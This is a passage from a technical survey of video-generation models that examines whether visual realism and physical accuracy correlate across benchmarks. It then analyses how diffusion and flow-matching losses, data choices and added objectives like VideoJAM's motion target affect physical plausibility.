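Seedance 2.5 leads on both looks and physics, in both image-to-video and text-to-video. In image-to-video, SANA-Video is the weakest on both. These two models produce most of the positive correlation of 0.73 between looks and physics, which drops to 0.23 without SANA-Video. In text-to-video, removing Seedance changes the correlation from 0.29 to −0.71. Some of the physical measures concern light, shadow and shape, which also affect how a clip looks. For mechanics and conservation laws alone, the correlations are 0.32 and 0.57, both positive but far from significant with six models.

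The PVBench results are also a reason to be careful about using language models to judge physics. When Chen and colleagues asked one to score the same physical properties directly, it gave the top mark 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for the measured quantities. Giving the top mark so often hides differences between models, which could mask a real correlation between visual quality and physical accuracy.

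### Across generations and within one

Visual quality and physical accuracy can improve together over the years even if they are unrelated among the models available at any one time. A new generation of models usually has more parameters, more training data and better captions, all of which could improve both. Within a generation, differences depend more on each developer's priorities. One developer may choose attractive training footage, while another may choose footage of robots at work.

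In PAI-Bench, the correlation between visual quality and plausibility depends largely on one older model, DynamicCrafter, which scores far below the others on both, with 73.7 for quality and 63.0 for plausibility. Across all 15 models, the correlation is 0.62, with an interval from about 0.16 to 0.86. Across the other 14, it is 0.06, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.57.

The models that belong to the same family allow a closer comparison, since their developers and methods are largely the same.

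| Change | Quality | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video, 2B to 13B parameters | 77.1 → 77.4 | 78.0 → 79.5 |
| Magi-1, 4.5B to 24B | 76.3 → 76.5 | 78.7 → 82.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 2B to 14B | 75.2 → 75.8 | 84.2 → 84.3 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B to 14B | 77.9 → 77.5 | 84.7 → 87.1 |
| CogVideoX to CogVideoX 1.5 | 76.3 → 76.6 | 80.9 → 80.3 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 to 2.5 (2B) | 75.2 → 78.0 | 84.2 → 84.9 |
| Wan 2.1 to Wan 2.2 (14B) | 77.3 → 77.5 | 84.3 → 87.1 |

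Both scores rise in five of the seven comparisons. Several of the gains are too small to mean much individually, but together they suggest that larger or newer versions of a model tend to improve on both. The relationship disappears across model families. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 models have the lowest quality scores after DynamicCrafter but better physics scores than most, while HunyuanVideo has high quality scores but worse physics scores than most.

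The gap between commercial and open models on WorldReasonBench may resemble a gap between newer and older models. For example, the open Wan 2.2 scores 17.5 for reasoning and 30.0 for quality, while the later, commercial Wan 2.6 scores 32.4 and 50.3. If so, Wu and colleagues' results are compatible with those of PAI-Bench, because Wu and colleagues compare two groups of models that are far apart, while most of the PAI-Bench models are close together.

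A narrow range also weakens a correlation for purely statistical reasons. Suppose looks and physics correlate at 0.6 across all models, and a study happens to include only models whose looks vary a third as much as usual. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the expected correlation in the study is

0.6 × ⅓ / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × ⅑) ≈ 0.24

With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study like Principia or PVBench would nearly always miss this one. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 models, roughly twice as many as PAI-Bench has.

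### "Unrelated" and "no guarantee"

These results, like those from Physics-IQ, are relevant both to the claim that visual realism and physical accuracy are unrelated and to the separate claim that realism doesn't guarantee correct physics.

The five tests don't establish the first claim. The strongest negative correlation comes from a measure of likeness to a reference clip, and the strongest positive one from a quality rating that includes reasoning. The results between these extremes are too uncertain to tell whether there is no relationship or a moderate one. They suggest that any link among current models is loose, and that quality scores like VBench's are a poor way to choose a model for physical accuracy.

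Many generated videos look realistic without being physically accurate. HunyuanVideo and Cosmos-Predict2.5 both match real footage on PAI-Bench's quality score, but their plausibility scores are 77.1 and 84.9, compared with 89.8 for real footage. On PVBench's text prompts, Wan 2.2 ranks second for looks and last for physics, and MiniMax H3's ranks are the reverse. Physion-Eval's annotators found faults in more than four fifths of the clips from five leading generators, although that study didn't measure how real the clips looked.

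A fairer test of the first claim would use human judgements of both properties. Zhou and colleagues collected nearly all the data this requires. They showed participants two clips made from the same caption and asked which had better video quality and which was more physically plausible. They then compared each human ranking with the matching automatic score and found correlations of 0.88 for quality and 0.86 for plausibility. Comparing the two human rankings with each other would show whether people also find the better-looking models more physically plausible, without relying on VBench or a language model. The result would still depend on what viewers notice, and untrained viewers miss many physical errors.

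## What the training loss rewards

The training objective is a formula, so arithmetic can show how much getting an event right lowers a generator's loss, compared with getting the picture right. Comparing finished models can't separate the objective's effect from those of the training footage, the model's size and the developer's priorities.

### A loss that counts pixels

Most video objectives build on squared error, so they share a weakness of PSNR in that a misplaced ball can add no more to the loss than a slight brightening of the whole frame. For example, a ball with a radius of 8 pixels covers about 201 pixels of a 256 by 256 frame. If its brightness differs from the background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, drawing it entirely outside its correct position adds about 0.0015 to the MSE, because 201 pixels are wrong where the ball should be and another 201 where it shouldn't. Brightening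 every pixel by 0.04 adds about as much.

Under plain squared error, a model that can't predict where the ball will go does better to leave it out than to put it in the wrong place. Leaving it out halves the error, because only 201 pixels are then wrong.

Some physical errors raise the loss more than others. If a bucket of paint should tip over but stays upright, half the frame may be wrong. But the loss gives little weight to physics when the outcome depends on something small or brief, such as whether two balls touch or a flame goes out.

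Harmless differences, on the other hand, can add a lot to the loss. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) shifted small photographs by one to four pixels, which hardly changed how they looked. In one example, a photograph shifted by two pixels was closer in squared error to a different photograph than to the original. Suppose half of the frame with the ball is grass whose brightness varies by about 0.1 from blade to blade. If the model draws the grass slightly out of place, so that the blades no longer line up, the MSE is about 0.01, more than six times the error from misplacing the ball.

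### Why plain regression blurs

Early video predictors produced a single guess at the next frames and were trained to minimise its squared error. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, explain why this fails when the future is uncertain. If a pixel is equally likely to take the value v₁ or v₂, the guess that minimises the expected squared error is (v₁ + v₂)/2 for a network of any size, even if the pixel never takes that value.

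In the illustration, suppose the ball is equally likely to roll to either of two places that don't overlap.

| The model's guess | Expected MSE |
|---|---|
| A normal ball in one of the two places | 0.00077 |
| No ball | 0.00077 |
| A half-transparent ball in both places | 0.00038 |

The best guess is an average image that can't occur in reality. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of twenty places, the best guess shows twenty balls, each at a twentieth of the normal contrast, so the ball in effect disappears. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) makes the same point about real footage, where the model treats subtle movements as noise because the average image minimises the error.

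Mathieu and colleagues also measured how badly regression did in practice. They gave networks four frames of sports and action footage and scored the predictions only where the picture moved. For the second predicted frame, the network trained on squared error reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.5 decibels. Repeating the last real frame reached 26.3 decibels, which corresponds to less than half the squared error. The best possible predictor would do at least as well as repetition on the footage it was trained for, because it could copy the frame itself. The trained network was evidently far from the best possible, although the researchers had trained it on a different collection of videos from the one they used for the test.

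To fix this, they added a second network that learns to tell real continuations from generated ones. A blend of two futures is easy to recognise as fake, so the predictor learns to produce only one. The predictions became sharper, but the added loss term directly rewards predictions that are hard to distinguish from real footage, which is close to the definition of visual realism.

### The denoising loss

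Diffusion models avoid the blur while still using squared error. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that the common diffusion objectives are all versions of one formula:

L(x) = ½ ∫ w(λ) E[ |ε̂(z, λ) − ε|² ] dλ, where z = αx + σε

- x is a real video, or its latent.
- ε is random noise, and E stands for the average over many draws of it.
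- z is the noisy video. α and σ set how much of the video and how much of the noise it contains.
- λ = log(α²/σ²) is the noise level. A low λ means heavy noise.
- ε̂(z, λ) is the network's estimate of the noise, from which its estimate of the clean video follows.
- w(λ) is the weight that the objective gives to errors at that noise level.

Kingma and Gao conclude that the weight w is the only real difference between these objectives. The table shows three of their weightings at three values of λ. At λ = −4 the noise is 7.4 times as strong as the signal, at λ = 0 the two are equal, and at λ = 4 the signal is 7.4 times as strong as the noise. Only the relative values within each row are meaningful.

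| Objective | Heavy noise | Equal | Light noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise prediction with a cosine schedule | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Flow matching | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 |

Wan and several other recent video generators use flow matching, which mixes video and noise as z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). At each t, the loss equals the squared error in the predicted clean video divided by t². The loss therefore still penalizes the ball error and the brightness error equally at any one noise level. The same calculation applies to latents, except that the loss compares latent values instead of brightness values.

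The improvement comes from splitting the prediction into many small steps. Suppose the ball is equally likely to roll right (x = 1) or left (x = −1). The estimate that minimises the squared error is tanh((1 − t)z/t²). At t = 0.9 and z = 0.9, the estimate is 0.11, which is close to the average of 0, which matches neither outcome, but slightly towards the right. The generator takes a small step in that direction and estimates again. By t = 0.3 and z = 0.5, the estimate is 0.999. The random starting noise determines whether the ball rolls left or right, and the finished clip shows one sharp ball.

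### Which noise levels settle motion and which settle texture

In heavy noise, only the largest features of a video remain visible, so the first steps of generation have to determine the layout. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) found that large features of images appeared first and details last. *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022) divides the noise levels for images into three groups. A model learns coarse features, such as the overall colours, at the heaviest noise levels, recognisable content at the middle levels, and only how to remove the remaining noise at the lightest.

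In *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps*, Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava (2025) measured when in this sequence video generators determine motion. They worked backwards from 76 real videos to the noise from which a generator would reproduce them. Then they regenerated each video, using a prompt that named a different subject over only a chosen range of noise levels. Using the new prompt early changed the motion as well as the subject, even though the prompt still described the same motion, while using it late changed the subject but mostly preserved the motion. In all three generators they tested, the boundary between these early and late effects lay between 700 and 900 on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise.

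Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Golden Data*, found a matching pattern in training. They damaged 120 training clips, either by degrading the picture or by shuffling the frames, and measured how much this changed the way training would adjust a generator. Degrading the picture made little difference at heavy noise. Shuffling the frames made little difference at light noise, where a generator learns texture, so at those levels it receives nearly the same training signal whether events happen in a possible or an impossible order.

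The ball example shows why only the heaviest noise really tests prediction. Suppose the ball takes one of two known paths that never overlap, and the noise is 7.4 times the full brightness range, which corresponds to t = 0.88. The ball is invisible in any single pixel, but an ideal observer who compared all 402 relevant pixels of one frame would pick the right path 75% of the time. With 49 frames, the observer would almost never be wrong, and accuracy would fall to 75% only at t = 0.98. Below that noise level, the network can in principle read the path from its input instead of predicting it. These figures are illustrative and assume an unusually simple choice. A real network has to consider many possible paths and uses the evidence less efficiently, so it would need lighter noise to read the path.

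Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, call this a "reconstruction shortcut". In a test inspired by the training study VideoJAM, they measured the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 on 1,000 videos. The loss stayed almost the same when they swapped in unrelated prompts or shuffled the frames. They infer that the model mostly refines pixels and doesn't work out motion, but the measurement supports only the conclusion that motion contributes little to the average loss. A model could be much worse at predicting a moving ball when the frames are shuffled without a visible effect on an average over every pixel. The loss rose sharply when they shuffled the input but scored the result against the original order. This would happen to any good denoiser, because the noisy frames are in a different order from the target.

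These findings suggest how a clip can look filmed while showing impossible events. The first denoising steps determine the ball's path, which may violate the laws of physics. The later steps sharpen that path without correcting it, because their training used noisy versions of real videos, in which the visible path was always correct. The order in which motion and texture appear has been measured, but this explanation of physical errors is a conjecture.

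### What a perfect model would learn

The best defence of the denoising loss is that a model at its exact minimum would generate videos with the same distribution as real ones. Kingma and Gao explain that if the network's estimate is the best possible at every noise level, generation exactly reverses the process of adding noise. Events that never happen in real videos would then never happen in generated ones. A model that gives some probability to a physically impossible clip could always lower its loss by moving that probability to clips that do occur, so the loss never favours an impossible clip over a possible one, however attractive it looks.

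The weights don't affect this conclusion as long as none is zero, because each noise level has its own best estimate. They do matter when a model can't do equally well at every noise level. Kingma and Gao also prove that if the weights never fall as the noise increases, as in flow matching, the loss is equivalent to a standard bound on the likelihood, which here is the probability the model assigns to real data with noise added.

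These mathematical results don't guarantee physically correct video, because the distribution in question is that of the training videos, which normally include cuts, cartoons and special effects as well as unedited footage. A perfect model would reproduce all of these in their usual proportions. It would have learned when objects obey gravity and when, as in a cartoon, they don't.

A developer also has only a finite number of videos. A model that exactly minimized the loss on them would reproduce those videos and nothing else. Theis and colleagues describe the equivalent for images, a lookup table of training pictures. Its samples look perfect, but it assigns a very low likelihood to any new picture. To produce anything new, a generator must miss the exact minimum in a useful way, and the theorem doesn't determine which ways are useful.

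Unfamiliar scenes are harder still. If no training video shows a row of dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck, the training loss is the same whatever the model would generate for that scene. The video it generates depends on how it generalises from other scenes, and Physics-IQ deliberately tests such cases.

### What an imperfect model gains most from

Theis and colleagues point out that different objectives lead to the same model only if the model can fit the data. Otherwise, each favours a different compromise. They show how weakly likelihood controls what a model generates by combining a very good model p with a bad model q:

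0.01p + 0.99q

The combined model takes 99% of its samples from the bad model and 1% from the good one, yet its log-likelihood on any real example is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats (6.6 bits), below the good model's. This bound is proven and holds for examples of any size. The penalty is this small only if the combined model still gives the lawful outcome a probability of about 1%. A model that ruled out what really happened would be penalized far more.

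Ho and colleagues' best-looking image model needed 3.75 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph, or about 11,500 bits in total. A model that went from 1% good samples to 100% could save at most 6.6 bits, less than 0.06% of that total. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the bits, 1.97 of the 3.75, described differences of about one brightness step out of 255, which nobody can see. Reducing this invisible part by 1% would save about 60 bits, nine times as much as making every sample good.

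The same reasoning applies to physics if p and q render textures equally well and differ only in what happens next. Theis and colleagues note that their combined model could still be good at filling in missing parts of a picture, because the visible part would show that p fits better. But if both models fit the opening frames of a video equally well, those frames give no reason to prefer p, and 99% of the continuations still follow the wrong physics.

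The usual reply to the exact-minimum argument is that a model with limited capacity and data reduces its loss most by first fixing the largest sources of error, which are mainly in appearance. The proofs and measurements make this plausible, but it remains a conjecture about what large generators learn. It also depends on how hard each improvement is to learn. A few regularities about falling and colliding apply to millions of clips, so a model may be able to learn them more easily than texture, which varies endlessly. Even if the model learns appearance first, it could learn physics once the easy gains in texture are used up. Motamed and colleagues leave open whether scaling the same training will be enough.

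The comparison in bits also applies most directly to the likelihood, which weights all noise levels equally, whereas most objectives in use give less weight to the lightest noise. Ho and colleagues' simplified loss already did so. Compared with training on the likelihood bound, it produced better-looking images but a slightly worse likelihood. The Fréchet inception distance, the image counterpart of the Fréchet video distance, improved from 13.51 to 3.17, while the likelihood bound went from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per value (lower is better for both). Giving more weight to heavy noise also gives more weight to motion and layout. But it doesn't separate the two, so the loss still trades off accuracy on a small ball against accuracy on the colours of the whole scene.

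The 2015 paper by Mathieu, Yann LeCun and a colleague called pixel prediction a promising way to learn about the content and dynamics of a scene. LeCun has since argued that models meant to understand the world should not predict pixels at all. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will flutter, and a model that has to produce every leaf uses capacity on details that don't affect what happens next. LeCun proposes predicting learned features instead, as V-JEPA does, so that the model can leave such details out.

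Diffusion answers part of this case, because a diffusion model only has to produce a believable arrangement of leaves, not predict the true position of each one, so unpredictable detail no longer forces it to blur. The argument about capacity still stands, and Ho and colleagues' count of invisible bits supports it, although reweighting and compression into latents already remove some of the wasted capacity. Predicting features has its own risk, because a model that can ignore detail may ignore the hairline crack that decides whether a glass breaks. Experiments are needed to determine whether predicting pixels makes a model much worse at physics, because the formula alone can't settle it.

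### Influences outside the loss

Some physical errors may have little to do with the loss. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) attributes physical errors to a flaw in self-attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a video to each other. The paper reports that changing a scaling factor in the network's position encoding makes the clips follow physical laws better. If such a change works without a new training objective, the loss can't be the whole explanation.

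Compression into latents is another possible cause. *MMPhysVideo* (2026) describes how the encoder shortens a video in time as well as reducing its height and width. If it packs four frames into one step of the latent, a collision that lasts a single frame survives only as a small change in that step. The loss is computed on latents, so it can't penalise errors in anything the encoder has discarded. But compression doesn't seem to remove everything relevant. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a linear probe can't distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones using the latents, but can using the internal activations of the denoising network. That network receives the video only as latents, so they must have contained the necessary information in a form the linear probe couldn't read.

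Image-to-video training rewards copying especially strongly. The 2026 technical report on Motif-Video 2B, a small open generator, says that a model that always sees the clean first frame can come to treat it almost as the answer, which preserves the scene's appearance but weakens its motion. Its developers therefore blur the first frame when the noise is heavy and sharpen it as the noise decreases. The report describes the exact schedule as a practical choice, not the result of a comparison, so its account of the problem is an informed judgement by engineers.

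The choice of footage also matters, because the loss only rewards reproducing what developers put into the training set. Luo and colleagues scored a sample of clips from Koala-36M, a large video collection, for visual quality and motion quality, and found a weak negative correlation of about −0.2. Only 21.9% of the clips were above the median on both, compared with the 25% expected if the scores were unrelated. The relative gap grows with stricter filters. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.4% of clips are in the top tenth on both, compared with 1% for unrelated scores. A developer who selects for visual quality alone will therefore tend to collect calmer footage.

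The motion score doesn't measure physics, so the effect on physical accuracy is a conjecture. But Luo and colleagues also say that developers typically remove clips with slight blur or irregular motion. A shattering glass or a bouncing ball can easily have both, so a filter meant to remove bad camerawork may also remove some of the most informative physical events.

After this training, many developers tune their generators on viewers' preferences. Viewers compare pairs of clips, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the generator towards clips that this network scores highly. The exact-minimum argument no longer applies, because the target is now whatever viewers choose. Untrained viewers miss many physical faults, as Physion-Eval showed. Suppose they notice the fault and choose the correct clip in 30% of comparisons, and otherwise choose the prettier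 clip. A pretty clip with impossible physics then beats a plain, correct one 70% of the time, so tuning favours the impossible clip, which the denoising loss never does. If the two clips are equally attractive, the same viewers favour the correct one, so tuning can also improve physics. Which effect is larger in commercial generators is unknown.

Developers can also favour appearance, whatever loss the training used, by comparing several trained versions of a video generator and releasing the best-looking one. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) argues that image researchers came to rely on sample quality in a similar way once likelihood proved unreliable, and that their goal shifted from learning the distribution of images to producing pleasing ones. The original Sora's tendency to cut to a new camera angle could have come from edited footage, from tuning or from choosing a version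 by its looks, and its clips alone aren't enough to tell which.

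## Training experiments that vary the data or the objective

To find out how the loss affects the physical accuracy of generated video, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the loss. Few experiments do exactly this. Some change the training videos and keep the loss, which tests whether a model can learn physics at all from a pixel-level objective when the footage is suitable. Others add a target to the loss but usually change something else as well.

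### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes, so no earlier footage could influence the results. Each scene shows a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling after being thrown sideways. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the other 29. A program then measured the speeds of the generated balls and compared them with the simulator's values.

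The researchers trained models with 22.5 to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. The largest model, trained on the most data, had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos of the rolling ball with speeds and sizes inside the training range. That is almost perfect, because measuring velocity in the simulator's own videos gives an error of 0.010.

Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within that range. More data didn't reliably reduce the error. The middle-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358 as the data grew, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better than the smaller ones. The models therefore learned from the denoising loss to reproduce the motion within the range the training videos covered, but they didn't learn that a ball keeps its speed whatever that speed is.

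The coverage of the training data mattered more than its quantity. In one test, the training balls rolled at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a speed between these ranges, the generated ball sped up or slowed down towards one of them. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it was accurate for most missing speeds that lay between trained ones, but not for those outside the trained range.

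Adding physically correct videos to the training data could introduce new physical errors. A model trained only on fast balls rolling to the right made slow balls roll too fast. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the same videos, some slow balls reversed direction just after the opening frames, although nothing had hit them. The researchers call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule.

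### New combinations of familiar objects

A separate experiment tested familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which fell and collided. Kang and colleagues kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing, trained on up to 60 others, and had people mark the clips that looked physically implausible.

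| Model size | Combinations in training | PSNR on new combinations | Implausible clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 25.5 | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 27.1 | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 27.3 | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 27.0 | 24% |

Scale helped, but the number of videos rose from 600,000 to 6 million along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

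The table also shows that a pixel score is a poor measure of such errors. Going from 30 to 60 combinations removed almost half of the implausible clips but raised the PSNR by only 0.2 decibels, or about 5% less squared error.

### Colour before shape

To find out what makes a training example "close", Kang and colleagues tested pairs of features against each other. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with a red square. The square turned into a ball as soon as generation began. A blue ball became a square, and the researchers found no exception in 1,400 tests of colour against shape. Colour also took priority over size in all 202 tests of that pair. The full order of priority, from highest to lowest, was colour, size, velocity, shape. The researchers suggest this could explain why generators often fail to preserve an object's shape.

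The pixel-level objective may partly explain this order. If the model draws a square as a circle of the same width, only 21% of the square's pixels are wrong, while the wrong colour makes all of them wrong. But pixel error doesn't predict the whole order. A ball moving at the wrong speed soon no longer overlaps its correct position, which produces the largest pixel error of these mistakes, yet velocity comes third.

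None of these experiments varies the objective. Kang and colleagues studied only video generators, so their results don't show whether a model that predicts features would also fail outside its training range.

### What later work confirms and disputes

The survey *World Models* (2026) still concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws. Two other studies suggest that the failures Kang and colleagues found depend on conditions their experiments didn't vary.

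The order in which a model generates frames is one such condition. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models on Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes and FlowFree puzzles on boards up to 8 by 8, then tested them on Sokoban with four or five boxes and FlowFree on 9-by-9 boards. Models that generate all the frames together, as Kang and colleagues' did, solved almost none of these larger puzzles. Models that generate one frame after another solved 32–51%, and further training that included their own videos raised this to 38–74%. Video models therefore don't inevitably fail outside their training range. But a larger Sokoban puzzle uses the same moves as a small one, whereas a ball at an unfamiliar speed moves differently in every frame.

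Generalisation also depends on which combinations of features appear in the training data. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) describes an image diffusion model trained on circles that varied in size, colour and background. The training images covered four of the eight combinations, and the model generalised well to the rest. In those images, each feature changed at least once while the others stayed the same. In the test of colour against shape, by contrast, the two features always changed together, so the training videos contained no evidence that they were independent. The square that became a ball is still an error, because the opening frames showed a square, but it is weaker evidence about scenes whose features vary separately in the training data.

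### Falling objects in a pre-trained generator

Commercial generators learn from far more varied footage than videos of simulated balls, but many still fail to show a released object falling. For *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) filmed 361 drops in offices, kitchens, parks and other places. They hung each object from an invisible wire and started the clip at the moment of release, so its starting speed was always zero. Eight generators, including Sora, Kling and Runway Gen 3, continued the scene from the first frame. In many clips the object stayed in the air, and in some it rose.

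The researchers then trained the open generator Open-Sora 1.2 on simulated drops without changing its loss. On the filmed drops, the average distance between the generated and the real path fell from 0.175 to 0.076, compared with 0.138 for the best other generator. Training on only 5,000 two-second clips, less than three hours of video, was enough to get the full benefit. The same training worked less well when the researchers first reset the denoising network to random values, so the improvement also depended on what the model had learned before.

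This experiment changes the data and adds some training but keeps the same objective, so the loss alone can't explain why the original model left objects hanging in midair. However, every added clip shows a drop, so the model may partly have learned to make suspended objects fall, which would be wrong for a lamp on a cord.

The new ability also weakened outside its training range, as happened with the simulated balls. The training objects hung at most 1.5 metres high and 3 metres from the camera. When Li and colleagues extended the simulated tests to heights of 2.5 metres and distances of 5 metres, the average error in the time of impact roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, and the overlap with the correct object (IoU) fell from 0.155 to 0.049.

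Some of the timing errors may come from ambiguity about the object's distance rather than from incorrect physics. The camera was half a metre above the ground, so an object 2.5 metres up and 5 metres away appears at the same point in the picture as one half its size, 1.5 metres up and 2.5 metres away. The higher object takes 0.71 seconds to land and the lower one 0.55. If a model generates the fall for the familiar distance when the object is at the other one, the timing is wrong by 0.16 seconds, but the motion still obeys the laws of physics.

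Li and colleagues used this ambiguity to check whether the model generates each possible outcome as often as it should. They trained it on new simulated drops in which every distance was equally likely. The probability of a drop time is then proportional to the time, within the possible range, so a drop of 0.8 seconds should occur twice as often as one of 0.4 seconds. The model generated 128 clips from each of 50 starting images. The individual paths were consistent with a real object at some height and distance, but the distribution of drop times differed significantly from the correct one for all 50 images. With samples of this size, a significant difference means that the generated and correct cumulative distributions are about 13 percentage points or more apart at some drop time.

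A model that minimized the denoising loss would reproduce the correct spread, but this model was still too far from the minimum when training ended.

### Shuffled frames and the size of the loss

Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJAM*, attribute poor motion to the objective itself, because colour and texture account for most of the pixel error. Their test compares the loss on ordinary videos with the loss on the same videos in the wrong order:

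1. Take a training video and make a copy with its frames in random order.
2. Add noise to both versions. There are 100 noise levels, from step 0, which is pure noise, to step 99, which is almost clean.
3. Let the generator, a model with 4 billion parameters, remove the noise from each version, and compute the usual loss.
4. Repeat this for 35,000 videos and average the difference in loss at each noise level.

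A model that has learned how things move should do worse on a video whose frames have been shuffled, because its predictions about the next frame no longer fit. The difference between the original and shuffled versions was close to zero until about step 60. In a separate test, the researchers found that these early steps determine the coarse motion of a generated video, and they conclude that the objective is insensitive to motion during those steps. Wang and colleagues' later test on Wan 2.1 gave a similar result.

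At the noisiest levels, though, even a model with perfect physics would show no difference. At step 0 the input contains no trace of the video, so the guess that minimises the squared error is the average of all videos that fit the caption. If this average looks about the same in every frame, call it m. The loss on a video with frames x₁, x₂ and so on is then

Σ |xₖ − m|²

Shuffling the frames reorders the terms of the sum without changing the total. The test becomes informative once the noise is light enough for some motion to be visible. If the noise levels are evenly spaced, the input at step 60 is 60% video and 40% noise, so a good deal of the video is already visible. The small differences just before step 60 are therefore better evidence for the claim than those near step 0.

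Training can still teach the network about frame order when shuffling the frames leaves the loss unchanged. The errors xₖ − m have the same total size in the original and shuffled videos, but they belong to different frames, so they would adjust the network differently. That would explain why Luo and colleagues, who measured the adjustment rather than the loss, found that shuffling made little difference at light noise rather than at heavy noise.

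### Motion as a second target

To give motion more weight, Chefer and colleagues trained the generator to predict it explicitly. They represented motion as optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two frames. They converted the flow into a video whose colour shows direction and whose opacity depends on distance, then compressed this video into a latent with the generator's own encoder. The network receives the noisy video and the noisy flow together, predicts both, and is trained to minimise the squared error over the two predictions.

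The added objective is also a squared error on a picture, but this picture leaves out most of the appearance. Motionless grass contributes almost nothing to it, even if the texture is detailed. But a small ball still covers little of the picture, and the researchers report that their method works less well when the moving object takes up little of the frame.

They trained two existing generators further in this way, using 3 million videos from the models' original training set. Viewers then compared clips from the new and the old versions for 128 prompts, with five viewers for each pair.

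| Model | Viewers who preferred the new version's motion | Viewers who preferred its visual quality | VBench motion score | VBench appearance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 82.0% | 77.3% | 78.3 → 93.7 | 75.2 → 75.1 |
| 30 billion parameters | 72.7% | 74.2% | 88.1 → 92.4 | 72.4 → 73.4 |

VideoJAM improved motion by both viewer preference and VBench score. Viewers also preferred the look of its clips, perhaps because the motion was better, although VBench's appearance score barely changed. The difference between motion and visual quality is clearer in a comparison with Kling 1.5, where viewers preferred the larger VideoJAM model's motion in 63.8% of cases but Kling's visual quality in 54.1%.

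The experiment changes more than the objective. The new versions used no new footage, but they had more training than the old ones and use their own motion predictions to steer each denoising step when generating clips. When the researchers turned off the motion prediction during generation, the smaller model's VBench motion score fell only from 93.7 to 90.1, which kept about three quarters of the gain over the original model's 78.3. That remaining gain must come from the further training, but showing how much of it comes from the new target would require a model given the same further training under the old loss.

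Coherent motion is also broader than physical accuracy. Physics was only one of four prompt categories, along with basic, complex and rotational motion. In one failed clip, a football moves smoothly but changes direction before the player's foot touches it.

### Rewards for the right path or the right outline

Li and colleagues also changed the training objective for their falling objects. They took the version of Open-Sora trained on simulated drops, had it generate whole clips, and rewarded it for matching the simulator's clips. One reward measured how much the object's outlines in the two clips overlapped, another compared optical flow, and a third compared estimated depth. The table gives results for filmed drops and for simulated drops of objects not used in training.

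| Training | Path error, filmed | Overlap, filmed | Path error, simulated | Overlap, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Open-Sora | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Simulated drops | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Simulated drops, then outline reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| Simulated drops, then flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Simulated drops, then depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

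Most of the improvement came from training on simulated drops, while each reward mainly improved one measure and worsened another. The flow reward reduced the path error on simulated drops by about a fifth, but it also reduced the outline overlap by almost half. The outline reward increased the overlap but made the path slightly less accurate.

Comparing the rewards nearly isolates the effect of the objective, because all three versions started from the same model and used simulated drops. But the flow version's learning rate was ten times as high as the others', so its adjustments were larger. The comparison with the version that had no reward isolates the reward's effect less well, because the rewarded versions also trained for longer. All the metrics concern the falling object, so they don't show whether the rest of the picture looked better or worse.

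### Borrowed features as a second target

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoREPA*, added a target from another model. They ran each training video through VideoMAEv2, a video encoder that recognises and describes footage but doesn't generate it. For every pair of small patches, within a frame or in different frames, they computed how similar the encoder's features were. Training then pushed the generator's internal features towards the same pattern of similarities. If the encoder gives nearly the same features to a ball in two frames, for example, the generator learns to do so too. The full loss is

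L = L_diff + λ L_relation

where L_diff is the usual denoising loss, L_relation is the average difference between the two sets of similarities, and λ is 0.5. The generator doesn't need the encoder after training.

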